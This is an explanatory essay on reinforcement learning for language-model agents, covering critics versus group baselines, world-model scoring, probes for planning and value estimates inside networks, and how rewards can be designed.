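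GRPO saves resources but doesn't assign credit to individual steps. If the agent finds the plate and picks it up but forgets to wash it, every step gets −0.58, and the reward doesn't show where the attempt went wrong. (A policy trained this way may still contain an estimate of its own chances of success.) GRPO also has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group, and it needs tasks that the agent can repeat from the same starting point.

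GiGPO recovers some step-level credit without a critic by finding moments at which different attempts received the same observation and comparing what followed. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO completed 86.7 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8 percent with GRPO. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes those figures and combines step-level credit with credit to whole attempts, in proportions that vary from step to step. It reports 96.9 percent for the combination, 85.9 percent for whole-attempt credit alone and 84.6 percent for step-level credit alone. But comparing attempts this way requires identical observations, which are common in a text game and probably much rarer on the open web.

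### When a critic is worth its cost

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO and PPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The researchers varied the batch size, the number of attempts used in each policy update. In the mathematics runs, a 3-billion-parameter model answered each problem in a single response. In the terminal runs, a 4-billion-parameter model typed commands into a computer for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests then determined the reward.

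They also varied how heavily PPO relied on the critic by adjusting λ to the length of the attempt. With heavy reliance, the final result kept almost none of its weight at the first token of a long attempt. It kept about 14 percent with moderate reliance and about 51 percent with light reliance. The table gives average scores on the test benchmarks, in percent.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, moderate reliance | PPO, light reliance |
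|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

The critic helped when batches were small, but this benefit disappeared as they grew. When PPO relied heavily on the critic, it fell behind in mathematics, scoring 46.3 percent at a batch size of 1,024.

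The explanation that Wei and colleagues offer concerns the direction in which each update moves the policy's weights. Luck in individual attempts makes that direction noisy, and a larger batch averages the noise away. A critic reduces the noise too, but its mistakes push the updates in a consistently wrong direction, and a larger batch doesn't correct that. They approximate how closely an update matches the ideal direction as

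similarity ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the batch size, ν (nu) measures the noise, and c is the similarity that an unlimited batch would reach, with 1 as a perfect match. Suppose PPO has a c of 0.9 and a ν of 100, while GRPO has a c of 1 and a ν of 400. At a batch size of 100, the similarity is 0.64 for PPO and 0.45 for GRPO. At 10,000, it is 0.90 for PPO and 0.98 for GRPO. The two are equal at a batch size of about 1,180.

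Longer tasks tend to favour the critic because one final reward covers more actions. In HalfCheetah, a simulation of a running robot, GRPO's noise rose from 144 with 5 actions per attempt to 4,032 with 200. At 200 actions, PPO with moderate or light reliance on the critic still outperformed GRPO at a batch size of 65,536. The terminal agents needed a larger batch than the mathematics models before GRPO caught up, which fits the pattern, but those two settings also differed in the model, the task and much else.

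The critic saved computing in small training runs. PPO at a batch size of 128 scored about as well on the terminal tasks as GRPO at 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The 91 hours exclude about 50 hours of training the critic beforehand, which several runs shared, but even with all 50 included, PPO would use less than half of GRPO's total. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 percent less computing. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

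### Critics that see more than the policy

Wei and colleagues gave their critics information that the policy didn't have, such as the answer to the mathematics problem or the tests for the terminal task. Venkatraman and his co-authors studied this idea directly. Having the answer makes the critic's task easier, because it only has to judge whether the attempt is heading towards that answer.

Giving the critic extra information doesn't bias the policy's training if that information is independent of the action the critic is helping to assess. In Sudoku, for example, the critic can see the solved grid, because the agent's next move can't change it. It can also see other attempts at the same puzzle and the rewards they earned. But it must not see the result of the current attempt, because it could then predict the reward perfectly, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

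The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter models on logic puzzles, program prediction and Sudoku. A critic with extra information led to higher reward than an ordinary critic in all four experiments, and it beat the group average wherever they tested both. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where the agent fills one cell per turn and an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to forecast the result. In the program task, the extra information was only three other attempts and their rewards, so the method doesn't always require a known answer.

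Wei and colleagues found much less benefit in mathematics. By the last token of a response, the informed critic accounted for 97 percent of the variation in reward and an ordinary critic for 53 percent, but the trained policies differed by at most 0.9 percentage points on validation problems. Their critics had more training beforehand, and each problem took only one response, so the extra information may have had less to improve. They did not make the same comparison for terminal agents.

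Venkatraman and his co-authors also proposed Tether, a method that combines the critic's forecast with the average reward of the other attempts in the group:

baseline = (1 − ρ) · average of the other attempts + ρ · critic's forecast

Training starts with ρ (rho) at 0 and adjusts it after each batch to the mixture that would have predicted the rewards best. In a second set of experiments, Tether beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks. It beat the group average on two, tied on one and did worse in Sudoku. These results are rewards during training, averaged over two or three runs. The methods with critics also used additional computing.

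Extra information of this kind has a drawback for an agent that consults its critic before acting, because an agent that already had the solved grid would not need to compare candidate moves.

### Critics in the training of large models

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that the developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used the paper's method, SAO, to train it as an agent. In SAO, the agent makes one attempt at each task and a critic estimates advantages, so training can use an attempt as soon as it ends instead of waiting for the rest of a group.

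Hou and colleagues trained the critic on a large amount of data beforehand, updated it twice for every policy update, and kept its attention layers fixed because they made training unstable. When assigning credit, they also left out the tokens that the environment produces, since the agent doesn't choose those.

In the published comparison of SAO and GRPO, a model with 30 billion parameters started at 23.0 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. GRPO, with the same measures to stabilise training as SAO, raised the score to 27.0 percent, and SAO raised it to 29.8 percent. SAO also led on four mathematics benchmarks. It used a batch size of 128, and the results of Wei and colleagues suggest that a critic should help at that size.

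Unlike GRPO, SAO trains on single attempts and uses a critic. To test how much the critic contributes, Hou and colleagues replaced its forecast with the average of the last eight rewards for the same task, and performance dropped well below SAO's. However, *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) reports a method that trains on single attempts without a critic and works in long runs and with large models. *Li²SAO* (2026) tried to reproduce SAO without the extensive preparation of the critic, and attributes its poor early results to the untrained critic. Its method starts with group comparisons and switches to the critic once the forecasts are good enough. The critic then helped in tasks with long sequences of tool use, but added little when the model answered in a single response.

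SAO's critic helps train the policy, which then acts without it, so the GLM-5.2 disclosure isn't evidence that a frontier model scores its options with a critic before acting. The disclosure also doesn't show how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their models, and GRPO's popularity in published research is weak evidence of how they do.

### Scoring what a candidate would lead to

Gao and colleagues tested a policy, a world model and a critic together in text games. Each was a separate set of weights added to the same 4-billion-parameter language model. At every step, the policy wrote four candidate commands, the world model predicted the game's response to each distinct command, and the critic forecast the chance of success from there. The agent carried out the command with the highest forecast. The policy and critic came from a partly trained PPO agent and stayed fixed during the test, which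 covered 274 ALFWorld games.

| How the agent chose its command | Games completed |
|---|---|
| One sample from the policy | 54.4% |
| Majority vote among four samples | 56.9% |
| Critic's score, with predictions from an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Critic's score, with predictions from a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic's score, with the true next observations | 70.4% |

The predictions therefore kept 9.5 of the 13.5 percentage points that perfect one-step foresight added to majority vote. They were exact for 99.7 percent of the observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26 percent of those that revealed new objects. A language model can infer, for example, that a plate will be clean after washing, but it can only guess what is in a closed drawer.

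The critic was weak at ranking most pairs of actions. The researchers tested it on 195 pairs whose success rates differed when they played on from each action, and gave it the true next observations. It ranked the better action first in only 57 percent of the pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It was right in 71 percent of the quarter of pairs where its scores differed most, and in 11 of the 12 pairs where one action succeeded in all three trials and the other in none. Some of its apparent errors may come from the test, because three trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate.

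A critic that is right 57 percent of the time can still help because the wrong choice usually makes little difference. The median gap between its scores for the two candidates was 0.008. It was more reliable when one action made success impossible. In ScienceWorld, a harder game of elementary science tasks, one task was to select a non-living thing and move it into a box. The game let an agent select the air, which cannot be put in a box. Critics trained with the method described next scored that action 0.03 to 0.34 and scored going to the hallway 0.54 to 0.80. When the researchers continued the game, none of 24 runs succeeded after selecting the air, while 19 of 24 succeeded after going to the hallway.

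### Training the policy on predicted comparisons

Scoring four candidates at every step is slow, so Gao and colleagues used the scores to train the policy instead. Their method, WM-PPO, carries out the first candidate as usual, but the world model and critic also evaluate the other three. If one of four different commands has the highest score, its advantage is +3/4 and each of the others gets −1/4. WM-PPO adds the updates from these advantages to the ordinary PPO updates. The average of the four scores estimates the value of the current situation, so it is also used as an extra training target for the critic.

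Comparisons that are barely better than chance could do harm if given full weight, so WM-PPO checks them against real results. For each main attempt, the agent returns to three randomly chosen steps, tries a different action and plays on to the end. The method groups the resulting comparisons by the size of the score gap and weights each group according to how much its recommendations recently improved the real outcome. Late in ScienceWorld training, recommendations in the group with the largest gaps were right in 84 percent of cases where the outcomes differed. Those with smaller gaps stayed close to chance and received little weight.

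With about the same number of steps in the game, WM-PPO reached success rates of 87.5 percent on ALFWorld and 52.9 percent on ScienceWorld, compared with 63.5 and 39.3 percent for ordinary PPO. In these tests the policy acted alone, without the critic or world model. On tasks that required heating, cooling or cleaning an object before putting it away, the WM-PPO agent put the object away too early in 17 percent of the attempts in which it had picked it up, compared with 41 percent for PPO.

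Not all of the ALFWorld gain came from predicting consequences. A version that made the same extra attempts but did not train on the predicted comparisons reached 78.5 percent. Three refinements of PPO without a world model reached 85.8 to 87.2 percent, though in only one run each. ScienceWorld is stronger evidence for the method, because extra attempts alone gave 40.8 percent there and the best other method reached 46.5 percent.

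The researchers also tested whether the agent needs to predict consequences. They replaced the world model and critic with a network trained to estimate the action value of each command directly. This reached 46.1 percent success on ScienceWorld, close to the 47.2 percent that WM-PPO reached without the extra target for the critic. Predicting the next observation made comparisons more accurate when the gaps were large, but the final policies differed little. When the researchers stopped updating the world model, success on ScienceWorld fell to 38.7 percent, about the same as ordinary PPO, because the improving policy reached situations unlike those in the world model's training data.

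WM-PPO used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO. Steps in a text game take little computing, so a developer could use the extra GPU-hours for more play instead. PPO with about 50 percent more steps reached 83.1 percent on ALFWorld but only 43.8 percent on ScienceWorld. The extra prediction makes more sense where each real step is slow or expensive.

But the method would often be hardest to use in those settings. WM-PPO checks its comparisons by returning to an earlier step and trying something else, which is easy in a game that always responds the same way, but a household robot can't return to the moment before it dropped a glass. The world model also predicts only one result per action, as the 2019 version of MuZero did. Gao and colleagues tested one small model in two games, with no more than 40 steps per attempt.

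The binary reward also made scoring easier. The critic only had to predict whether the agent would finish one stated task, and nobody had to weigh finishing it against a broken mug or an empty battery.

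## Can a policy network weigh outcomes without a separate critic or planner?

After training with WM-PPO, the agent usually cleaned a plate before putting it away, even though it no longer had a critic or a world model. Its policy network may have learned this as a habit, or it may have predicted internally that putting a dirty plate in the cabinet would fail. A high success rate fits both explanations. Psychologists have the same problem with a rat that presses a lever for food, since the rat may expect the food or may simply have learned to press the lever.

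### A test for habit

In the early 1980s, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues developed a test called outcome devaluation. A rat first learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then remove the lever, let the rat eat some pellets and make it ill afterwards, which gives it an aversion to them. They then put the lever back but deliver no pellets, so the rat can't learn anything new from pressing. If it now presses much less than rats that never fell ill from the pellets, it must be combining two facts it learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are bad. If it presses just as much, it is acting on habit. Rats tend to stop pressing if their training was moderate, but often carry on if it was very long.

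An engineer could run the same test on the household robot by freezing its weights and making a delivery worthless, for example because the person in the living room has gone out. If the robot looks one step ahead, the critic has to score a delivery as 0 instead of 10 or 8. The total for carrying the glass quickly then drops from 0.5 to −6.5 and the total for carrying it slowly from 5.6 to −2.0, while charging stays at 3.0, so the robot goes to the charger at once. If the robot acts on its policy alone, it still carries the glass quickly 60 percent of the time.

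A critic alone isn't enough to pass the test. Suppose a network estimates the action value of carrying slowly without predicting any outcome. It stores only the total, 5.6, and not the 7.6 points from the delivery or the −2 from the risk of breakage and the battery, so the engineer can't remove the delivery's points without retraining the network. Weighing outcomes requires both predicting what an action leads to and scoring the result.

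A policy network can also react to its input without weighing outcomes. If the camera shows an empty living room and the robot stays in the kitchen, it may have weighed the outcome, or it may have learned a habit from the many empty rooms it had seen in training. A convincing test needs a combination of circumstances that never occurred in training. Naderi and colleagues came fairly close with their Crafter critic. In 82 percent of states, nearby water raised the critic's forecast more when the agent was short of water and health, and the equivalent held for food in 83 percent. But the agent had encountered thirst and water together throughout its training, and the researchers tested the critic, not the policy.

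### Values implied by probabilities

A policy can imply values even if nobody has trained a critic. Suppose an agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices somewhat random. Its best possible policy then satisfies

ln π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

where τ (tau), the temperature, determines how much randomness counts, and Q and V include the future bonuses. The right-hand side is the advantage divided by the temperature. V is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when two actions are compared:

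Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = τ · (ln π(a|s) − ln π(b|s))

The robot carries the glass quickly with probability 0.6 and slowly with probability 0.3. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities imply that carrying quickly is worth ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.69, more than carrying slowly. The critic instead rated carrying slowly 5.1 higher than carrying quickly. A policy that matched the critic's values at this temperature would carry slowly about 93 percent of the time, charge 7 percent of the time and carry quickly less than 1 percent of the time.

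So either the robot's policy has different values from its critic, or the formula doesn't describe the policy. A trained policy and its critic can favour different things, as happened in the platform game CoinRun. But the formula holds only for a policy that is already the best possible for the task, and this robot's policy isn't, because it learned its habits on half-empty glasses and has not adjusted to full ones.

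The formula also fails in other common cases. AlphaGo's first policy network learned to imitate people, so its probabilities reflected how often people played a move, and a popular mistake would look valuable. If training gives no bonus for randomness, the best policy puts all its probability on the best action, and less extreme probabilities mostly reflect how far training has progressed. Even where the formula applies, calculating the gap in value requires knowing the temperature. At a temperature of 5, the same two probabilities imply a gap of 3.5.

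Language models learn most of their probabilities by imitating text, so reading those probabilities as values would be a mistake. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, use a version of the formula that compares the trained model with a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. Training penalises departures from the reference, and a number β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. For the best policy under that penalty,

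Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = β · [ln(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) − ln(π(b|s)/π_ref(b|s))]

Suppose the robot's old policy is the reference, β is 5, and training on the critic's scores runs until the policy can't improve. The robot then carries quickly with probability 0.376, carries slowly with probability 0.521, and charges with probability 0.103. Comparing these probabilities with the old ones recovers the critic's gap of 5.1 between carrying slowly and carrying quickly. The new probabilities alone would suggest a gap of only 1.6.

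Kang and colleagues also assume that each action leads to one certain next state, which lets them follow the value from one token to the next. This is true when a model adds tokens to its own text, but a web page may respond to a click in several ways, and a glass may slip from a robot's grip. Because they don't assume that ordinary training produces a policy that fits the formula, they add a term to the training objective. It pushes the sum of the log-ratios over a response towards the response's reward, measured against the group average. The policy then also acts as the critic during training. The method beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks.

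But a policy that fits the formula perfectly could still fail the devaluation test. For example, a fixed table of the right probabilities fits the formula without predicting anything. Researchers have to examine a network's internal computations to find out whether it predicts the outcomes of its actions.

### Lookahead in Sokoban and chess

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, researchers used an actor-critic method to train a network called DRC to play the game. DRC has no world model or search algorithm, but it has a memory and updates its internal state several times before each move, which could let it do something like a search.

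In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for saying that such a network plans. It has to form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let the evaluated sequences influence its choice of moves. They tested a DRC network with three layers and three passes per move, trained on 250 million moves.

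They looked for the plans with linear probes, simple classifiers that multiply each of a network's internal numbers by a fitted weight and add up the results. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted in which direction the agent would next push a box off it, if ever, and another predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Both used only the 32 numbers that a layer holds for that square, yet they far outperformed linear probes given the raw board. Probes that also used the numbers for neighbouring squares did little better, so the network seems to store each part of its plan at the square it concerns.

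When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though some routes had gaps. The network built several routes at a time, extending them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, it began with a short route that was impossible and replaced it with a longer one. In another, it reassigned a box to a different target. These revisions are the evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but they come from selected examples.

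The evidence that the plans affect the agent's behavior is stronger. When Bush and colleagues changed the internal numbers to represent a different route, they could steer the agent into forming and carrying out that plan. Taufeeque and colleagues had similarly controlled a Sokoban agent in 2024 by using probes to edit its internal state. They also found that the agent solved more levels when given extra passes, and that in hard positions it sometimes walked in circles, which gave it more passes before it committed to a push. In the network that Bush and colleagues studied, the plans appeared at the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra passes.

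A network without memory or repeated passes can look ahead a little too. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with its search turned off. They used puzzles in which the best first move depends on a particular follow-up after the opponent's reply. One square at a time, they replaced the network's internal numbers with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this at the square where the follow-up would land made the network much less likely to find the first move, while doing it at most other squares had far less effect. A probe also predicted the follow-up move with 92 percent accuracy. The puzzles were ones that this network solved and a weaker one did not, so the results show that the network can look ahead, but not that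 it does so in every position.

In both games, changing the network's internal representation of a future move changed the move it made in the present, which ordinary habit doesn't explain. But a box on a target was always good and checkmate always won, so the experiments didn't show what these networks would do if an outcome stopped being valuable. The networks may predict consequences for one fixed purpose that nobody can change separately from the predictions.

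### Does high ability require prediction and evaluation?

Lookahead is unusually useful in Sokoban and chess, so these networks could be exceptions. But a 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues suggests that at least the ability to predict outcomes is general. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can fully observe them, that the rules don't change, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent accepts goals made up of several steps, and that its chance of success is close to the best possible for every goal up to a certain length. Under these assumptions, someone can work out the approximate probability of each result of each action from the agent's choices alone. The approximation improves as the goals get longer and the agent becomes more reliable.

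In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices. Suppose the glass slips one time in five when the robot keeps its pace. The robot chooses between two goals for its next 100 walks through the doorway, either at most k slips or more than k. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely, so it prefers "more than k" when k is 5 and "at most k" when k is 50. It switches when k is about 20, which shows that the probability of a slip is about 20%.

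The theorem gives no such guarantee for an agent that pursues only immediate goals. It also doesn't imply that the agent has a separate world model or consults one before acting. The agent's choices contain the information, much as the best policy's probabilities contain its values. The goals come from outside the agent, so the theorem doesn't cover how an agent decides which outcomes are good.

A less formal argument, common among researchers who worry about advanced AI, covers evaluation as well. A robot that finds the kitchen door jammed for the first time has no habit to follow. It has to think of things to try, predict what would happen, and reject the ideas that would end badly. For a harder task, such as finding a cure for a disease, no one can write down the thousands of steps for a system to imitate. Any system that succeeds must therefore be able to propose plans, predict their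 results, and tell good results from bad. On this view, one network may perform all three functions without separate parts for each, and many of the proposals still come from habit.

The weak point is the assumption that a system with some way to evaluate outcomes must evaluate them when it acts. Much of the evaluation can happen during training, and learned habits can combine to cover a situation that none of them fits alone. Some theory supports this. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those that fit its experience, and searches through all possible futures. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaces the search with learning. Its agent, Self-AIXI, predicts its own future behaviour, estimates what each available action would be worth if it went on behaving that way, and takes the best one. Each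 choice improves slightly on its past behaviour, and its later predictions include the improvement.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's. The proof requires that the environments and policies Self-AIXI considers include the real environment and its own policy. It also relies on a further condition that the researchers find plausible but have not proved. In small experiments, a workable approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. An agent may therefore be able to do without a deep search, but these results don't show that it can do without evaluation, because Self-AIXI still compares action values before every step.

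A language model can also weigh outcomes by writing down several options, describing what each would lead to, and comparing them before it acts. The same policy network does all of this, without a critic. A single pass through the network can perform only as many successive steps as it has layers, but writing removes that limit because everything the model has written becomes input for the next token. However, the written comparison may not determine the action, and a model can also act without writing one.

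### Estimates of success inside language models

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for value estimates inside models that had no value head, prompted by the formula that links probabilities to values. They used temporal-difference learning to train a probe, a small network that predicts from one layer's output whether the model will answer a question correctly. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those that had the smallest weights. The predictions hardly got worse, even when less than 1 percent of the inputs remained. The researchers call these remaining inputs "value neurons", where a neuron is one number in the layer's output.

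The probe's forecasts are only modestly accurate before the model begins its answer. Given one question the model will get right and one it will get wrong, the probe ranks them correctly 67 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 62 percent for ranking by question length alone. Once the answer is complete, the probe is right at least about 80 percent of the time.

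The researchers next took a 7-billion-parameter model, set the top 1 percent of value neurons in a single layer to zero, and tested it on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. For comparison, they separately set to zero the same number of neurons chosen at random and the same number chosen by Wanda, a standard measure of importance. The unaltered model solved 75.2 percent of the problems.

| Layer | Value neurons silenced | Random neurons silenced | Important neurons (Wanda) silenced |
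|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Silencing the value neurons in layer 2 also lowered the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 93.0 to 52.8 percent. Scores on two tests of factual recall barely changed, with one rising 3.6 points and the other falling 3.0, so the damage seems to be specific to reasoning.

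Xu and colleagues call the silencing results preliminary. They have not shown that probes trained on other sets of answers would pick the same neurons. Some of the chosen neurons may also be among the few with unusually large activations, and zeroing those can disrupt everything the later layers do. Four further comparisons in layer 2 targeted features of this kind and lowered the MATH500 score by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. This makes it less likely that such disruption explains the drop, but doesn't rule it out.

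A model's failure at mathematics without its value neurons doesn't show that it had been weighing outcomes, even if those neurons were identified correctly. Neurons that track the progress of a calculation would also help to forecast success, and the model would fail without them too. Nor does a forecast for the current state compare one action with another. The estimates don't depend on training by reward, either. The model shared far more of its top 1 percent of value neurons with its version from before reinforcement learning than would be expected by chance, so much of the information seems to come from learning to predict text.

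A second kind of probe tracked the temporal-difference error, the change in the chance of success after each paragraph. Three models wrote four versions of every paragraph, and the researchers kept the version that this probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3 percent, compared with 66.1 percent when they picked a version at random. A simple program using information from inside the models therefore chose better than the models did on their own.

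### When the right ranking leads to the wrong choice

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied this gap for actions in *Represented but Not Used*, using three open models with 7, 20 and 32 billion parameters. In the Grid task, a model had to reach a goal on a 5 by 5 map, moving one cell at a time and seeing only the adjacent cells. The prompt listed every obstacle found so far. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model had to find and buy a product that matched a description.

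The models often alternated between two actions. The smallest model did so in 81 percent of its Grid runs and reached the goal in 13 percent. It repeated moves even though the prompt already contained the information it needed to choose better ones, which looks like habit by Dickinson's standard.

The researchers trained linear probes to rank the available actions from the model's internal numbers before it had written anything. For Grid, they based the correct ranking on the shortest path on the map known so far. For WebShop, they let the model continue 40 times from each product it might click and averaged the rewards. They then compared the probe's top action with the model's choice in the same situation. They also tried to improve the model's choices by editing these numbers while it acted.

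| Task and model | Choice wrong, probe right | Result without editing | Result with editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 7 billion | 58.3% | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Grid, 20 billion | 37.5% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Grid, 32 billion | 34.2% | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 43.9% | 0.473 | 0.501 |
| WebShop, 20 billion | 39.8% | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| WebShop, 32 billion | 39.8% | 0.358 | 0.452 |

The results are the share of runs that reached the goal in Grid and the average reward in WebShop. In WebShop, the models chose the better product only about half the time, while the probes picked it more than 80 percent of the time. The model was right and the probe wrong in less than 2 percent of Grid situations and in 8 to 13 percent of WebShop situations.

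Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent which action is better but often fail to use that information when choosing. If so, more training on predicting outcomes wouldn't help much with these mistakes, because they happen when the models turn an estimate into a choice. But the conclusion depends on what the probe found.

### What a probe can and can't show

The researchers trained their probes on correct rankings, which the models never received, so a probe can learn to compute a ranking itself from other information in the network. In Grid, the prompt contains the agent's position, the goal and the known obstacles, and a separate set of probes recovered almost the whole map from the model's internal numbers. A probe that combines a map with a learned rule for distances would rank moves well even if the model never compared them.

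Luo and colleagues guarded against this by using a linear probe, which can only add up weighted numbers and so can't do much calculation of its own. They also compared the probe with a rule that ranks moves by distance to the goal and ignores obstacles. Where a known obstacle required a detour, the rule gave the wrong answer, but the probe still tended to give the right one. This makes it more likely that the model had worked out at least part of the ranking.

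An agent's internal state can also help predict its behaviour when it doesn't seem to plan. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tried to forecast the next five moves of several Sokoban agents. Seeing the most visited line of MuZero's search raised accuracy from 40 to 87 percent. Seeing the internal state helped moderately for a DRC agent, and about as much for IMPALA, an ordinary actor-critic agent that plays such puzzles poorly. The internal state may hold a plan, or it may just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The DRC agent also had a tenth of the training that Bush and colleagues gave theirs, so it may have planned less.

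Editing the network is the better test of whether it uses the information. Luo and colleagues first shifted the model's internal numbers in the direction the probe associates with a higher value for one action. This had little effect on the model's preferences, and larger shifts had more effect only in some layers. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, followed the plans that researchers wrote into it.

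A different method produced the edits behind the gains in the table. For Grid, the researchers compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a certain cell was marked free or blocked. They measured how the model's internal numbers differed within each pair and learned which differences went with which changes in the value of the moves. Adding such a difference in the later layers shifted the model's choices more reliably. But marking a cell as blocked changes more than the value of a move, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, so the edit may work partly by making the model act as if there were an obstacle.

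The probe also decided which action each edit should favour. It had learned from correct distances or from thousands of trial continuations, so in these runs the model in effect had an outside critic. The gains show that a policy's choices respond to such a critic, but not that the model had a preference of its own that it failed to act on. Some of the gains are small. In Grid, the middle model reached the goal on 64 of 100 maps, up from 58.

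The models wrote little or nothing before choosing. Two of them have no reasoning mode, and the third ran with its reasoning set to low. A model that compares its options in writing could write down an estimate from its middle layers, and the next pass could then use it. Luo and colleagues did not test whether writing out the comparison closes the gap.

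## How can drives be built into the reward and the value network?

A policy that predicts outcomes well still needs something that makes one outcome count as better than another. For the household robot, a person chose the numbers. Designers can also make the reward depend on the robot's condition, fix part of the critic in advance, or let a computer search for the numbers.

### An inherited evaluation network

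In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents could learn if natural selection was their only feedback. They simulated a world of plants, predators, trees and walls. Each agent had an action network, which chose its moves, and an evaluation network, which scored the agent's situation based on what it sensed. Agents inherited both networks from their parents, with some mutation. During an agent's life, only the action network changed. Learning made a move more likely if the score rose after it and less likely if the score fell.

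An agent whose evaluation network happened to score nearby plants highly learned to approach them, even though nobody had specified that plants were good. It therefore ate more and left more offspring with the same network. An agent whose network scored predators highly learned to approach predators instead.

Like a critic, the evaluation network scores situations, but it doesn't learn to predict any reward. The change in its score serves as the reward that trains the action network.

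Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution did better than populations with only one. They published no statistical tests and few of their settings. For *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo therefore rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials with each kind of agent. A trial ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps.

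| Kind of agent | Average survival (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random moves | 864 |
| Evolution alone | 837 |

Combining evolution and learning worked best again, but it did only about 6 percent better than learning alone, and evolution alone did worse than moving at random. The short trials may be part of the reason, since evolution needs many generations. Ackley and Littman, by comparison, followed one population for millions of steps. The form of the networks also mattered more than evolution did. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced both networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, the agents survived about 202 steps longer.

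Ackley and Littman's long simulation run showed that inherited values can decay while the population goes on behaving well. Over many generations, behavior that agents had learned became innate. An agent that avoids predators from birth loses little if its evaluation network wrongly scores predators highly, so selection stops removing the error.

### The best reward can differ from the designer's goal

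The 2020 paper *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* calls a reward function aligned with evolution if maximising the reward also maximises the agent's fitness. It describes evolution as slowly aligning reward with fitness. A designer who can measure success directly might expect to skip this process and use that measure as the reward.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that this can be a mistake. They defined the optimal reward function as the one that leads to the highest average fitness when a particular agent learns from it in a particular range of environments:

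r* = the reward function r that maximises the expected value of F(h)

Here h is everything that happens in the agent's life while it learns from r, and F is the designer's measure of success, which the agent never receives.

In their first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which it was not hungry added 1 to its fitness. Water added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and measured the agents' fitness with each.

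| Agent's condition | Added to fitness | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent is fed for only one step after eating, so it spends most of its life in the first two conditions. In those conditions, the best reward includes a penalty of 0.04 for thirst, although thirst doesn't count in the designer's measure. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one had such a penalty. When the penalty was much larger, the agents drank so often that they ate too little.

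The penalty helps because the agent has limited time to learn. If only food earns a reward, the agent has to discover that a drink now makes a meal possible many steps later. With a thirst penalty, drinking improves the reward immediately. The agents used Q-learning, which learns action values from experience. It would eventually find the best policy for a fitness-based reward too, but the agents' lifetimes were too short for that. Sorg, Singh and Lewis state more generally in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that when an agent is limited in its ability to achieve its goals, the designer can gain by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

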